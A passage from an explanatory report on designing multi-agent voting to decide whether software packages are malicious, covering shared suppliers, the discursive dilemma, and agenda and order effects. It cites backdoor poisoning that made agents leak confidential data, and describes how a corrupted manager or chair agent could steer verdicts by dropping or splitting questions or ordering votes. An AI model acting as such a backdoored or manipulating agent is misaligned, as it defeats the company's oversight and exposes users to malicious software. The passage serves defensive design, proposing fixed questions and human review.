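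A supplier can also corrupt every agent that uses its model, deliberately or because someone has tampered with the training data. Reid and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and others, who planted a hidden trigger in a model by poisoning a small part of its fine-tuning data. The trigger survived later training and made agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time.

The company should therefore count suppliers as well as agents when it estimates *f*. One bad supplier corrupts two of ten agents if five suppliers provide two each, but all ten if it provides them all. Different brand names don't guarantee different suppliers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no public link between the models.

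The 2026 report suggests that companies consider checking which agents share a base model, training data or prompts, and varying these where possible, weighing the benefit against the cost. When other organizations run the agents, the company may be unable to check unless its agreement with them requires disclosure.

### The same answers, opposite verdicts

Someone who controls neither the agents nor the count can still influence the outcome by dividing up the question. Suppose a package counts as malicious only if it both reads saved passwords and sends data to an unknown server. Three honest agents examine it:

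| Agent | Reads passwords? | Sends data out? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company blocks the package if it votes on the two facts and draws the conclusion itself, but installs it if it asks the agents for their conclusions. Each agent's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers contradict each other.

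The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. They proved in 2002 that no voting method can avoid such problems if it meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any consistent set of answers from each agent.
- It gives every agent the same influence.
- It settles each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question.
- Its output is always complete and consistent.

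The company has to give up one of these, usually by letting either the votes on the facts or the votes on the conclusion decide. Anyone who can make that choice after seeing the answers can sometimes choose the verdict. This can happen even when the margins are wide. If four of ten agents answer "yes" to both questions, three only to the first and three only to the second, each fact wins seven to three, but the conclusion loses six to four.

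The choice also affects which mistakes the company makes. Suppose ten honest agents are each right about each fact 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The table shows how often each method gives the right verdict:

| What is true of the package | Vote on the facts | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts (malicious) | 81% | 48% |
| One of them (safe) | 91% | 98% |
| Neither (safe) | 99% | Over 99.9% |

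Voting on the facts catches far more malicious packages than voting on the conclusion, because an agent that misses one fact can still contribute a correct finding on the other. When two corrupted agents always answer "no", voting on the facts still catches 46% of malicious packages, compared with 24% for voting on the conclusion. It also blocks more safe packages.

### Who divides the task

A manager agent that splits a request into subtasks decides which facts the other agents vote on. A corrupted manager can leave out a question, such as whether the package runs hidden code during installation, or split the charge that a package is malicious into more conditions. If the company blocks a package only when votes confirm every condition, the ten honest agents catch 81% of malicious packages with two conditions, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Both tactics can work even if every group answers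 its own question honestly and carefully.

An honest manager's mistakes matter for the same reason. The 2026 report cites Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an agent that carried out the plan, and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of the errors passed to them. Reid and colleagues suggest checking both that each agent did its own part and that the final output meets the user's original request.

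### Options and order

Whoever sets the options can split the opposition, as the sandbox option did in the section on voting. The order of the votes can be just as powerful. Suppose three agents rank the options like this:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Install | Sandbox | Block |
| B | Sandbox | Block | Install |
| C | Block | Install | Sandbox |

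By two votes to one, "install" beats "sandbox", "sandbox" beats "block", and "block" beats "install". If the company compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair that wants the package installed only has to start with "sandbox" against "block". Drawing the order at random would give each option an equal chance of winning and stop the chair from choosing the winner, but it wouldn't make the result any better justified.

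Order matters in discussion too. The 2025 report suggests testing whether a random or rotating speaking order changes the result.

The company can limit all of these powers by fixing the questions, the options and the rule that connects them before any agent answers. In the blind round, it can ask every agent for the individual facts, an overall verdict, and any danger the questions have left out. If the votes on the facts conflict with the vote on the verdict, a person should look at the package before the company installs it.
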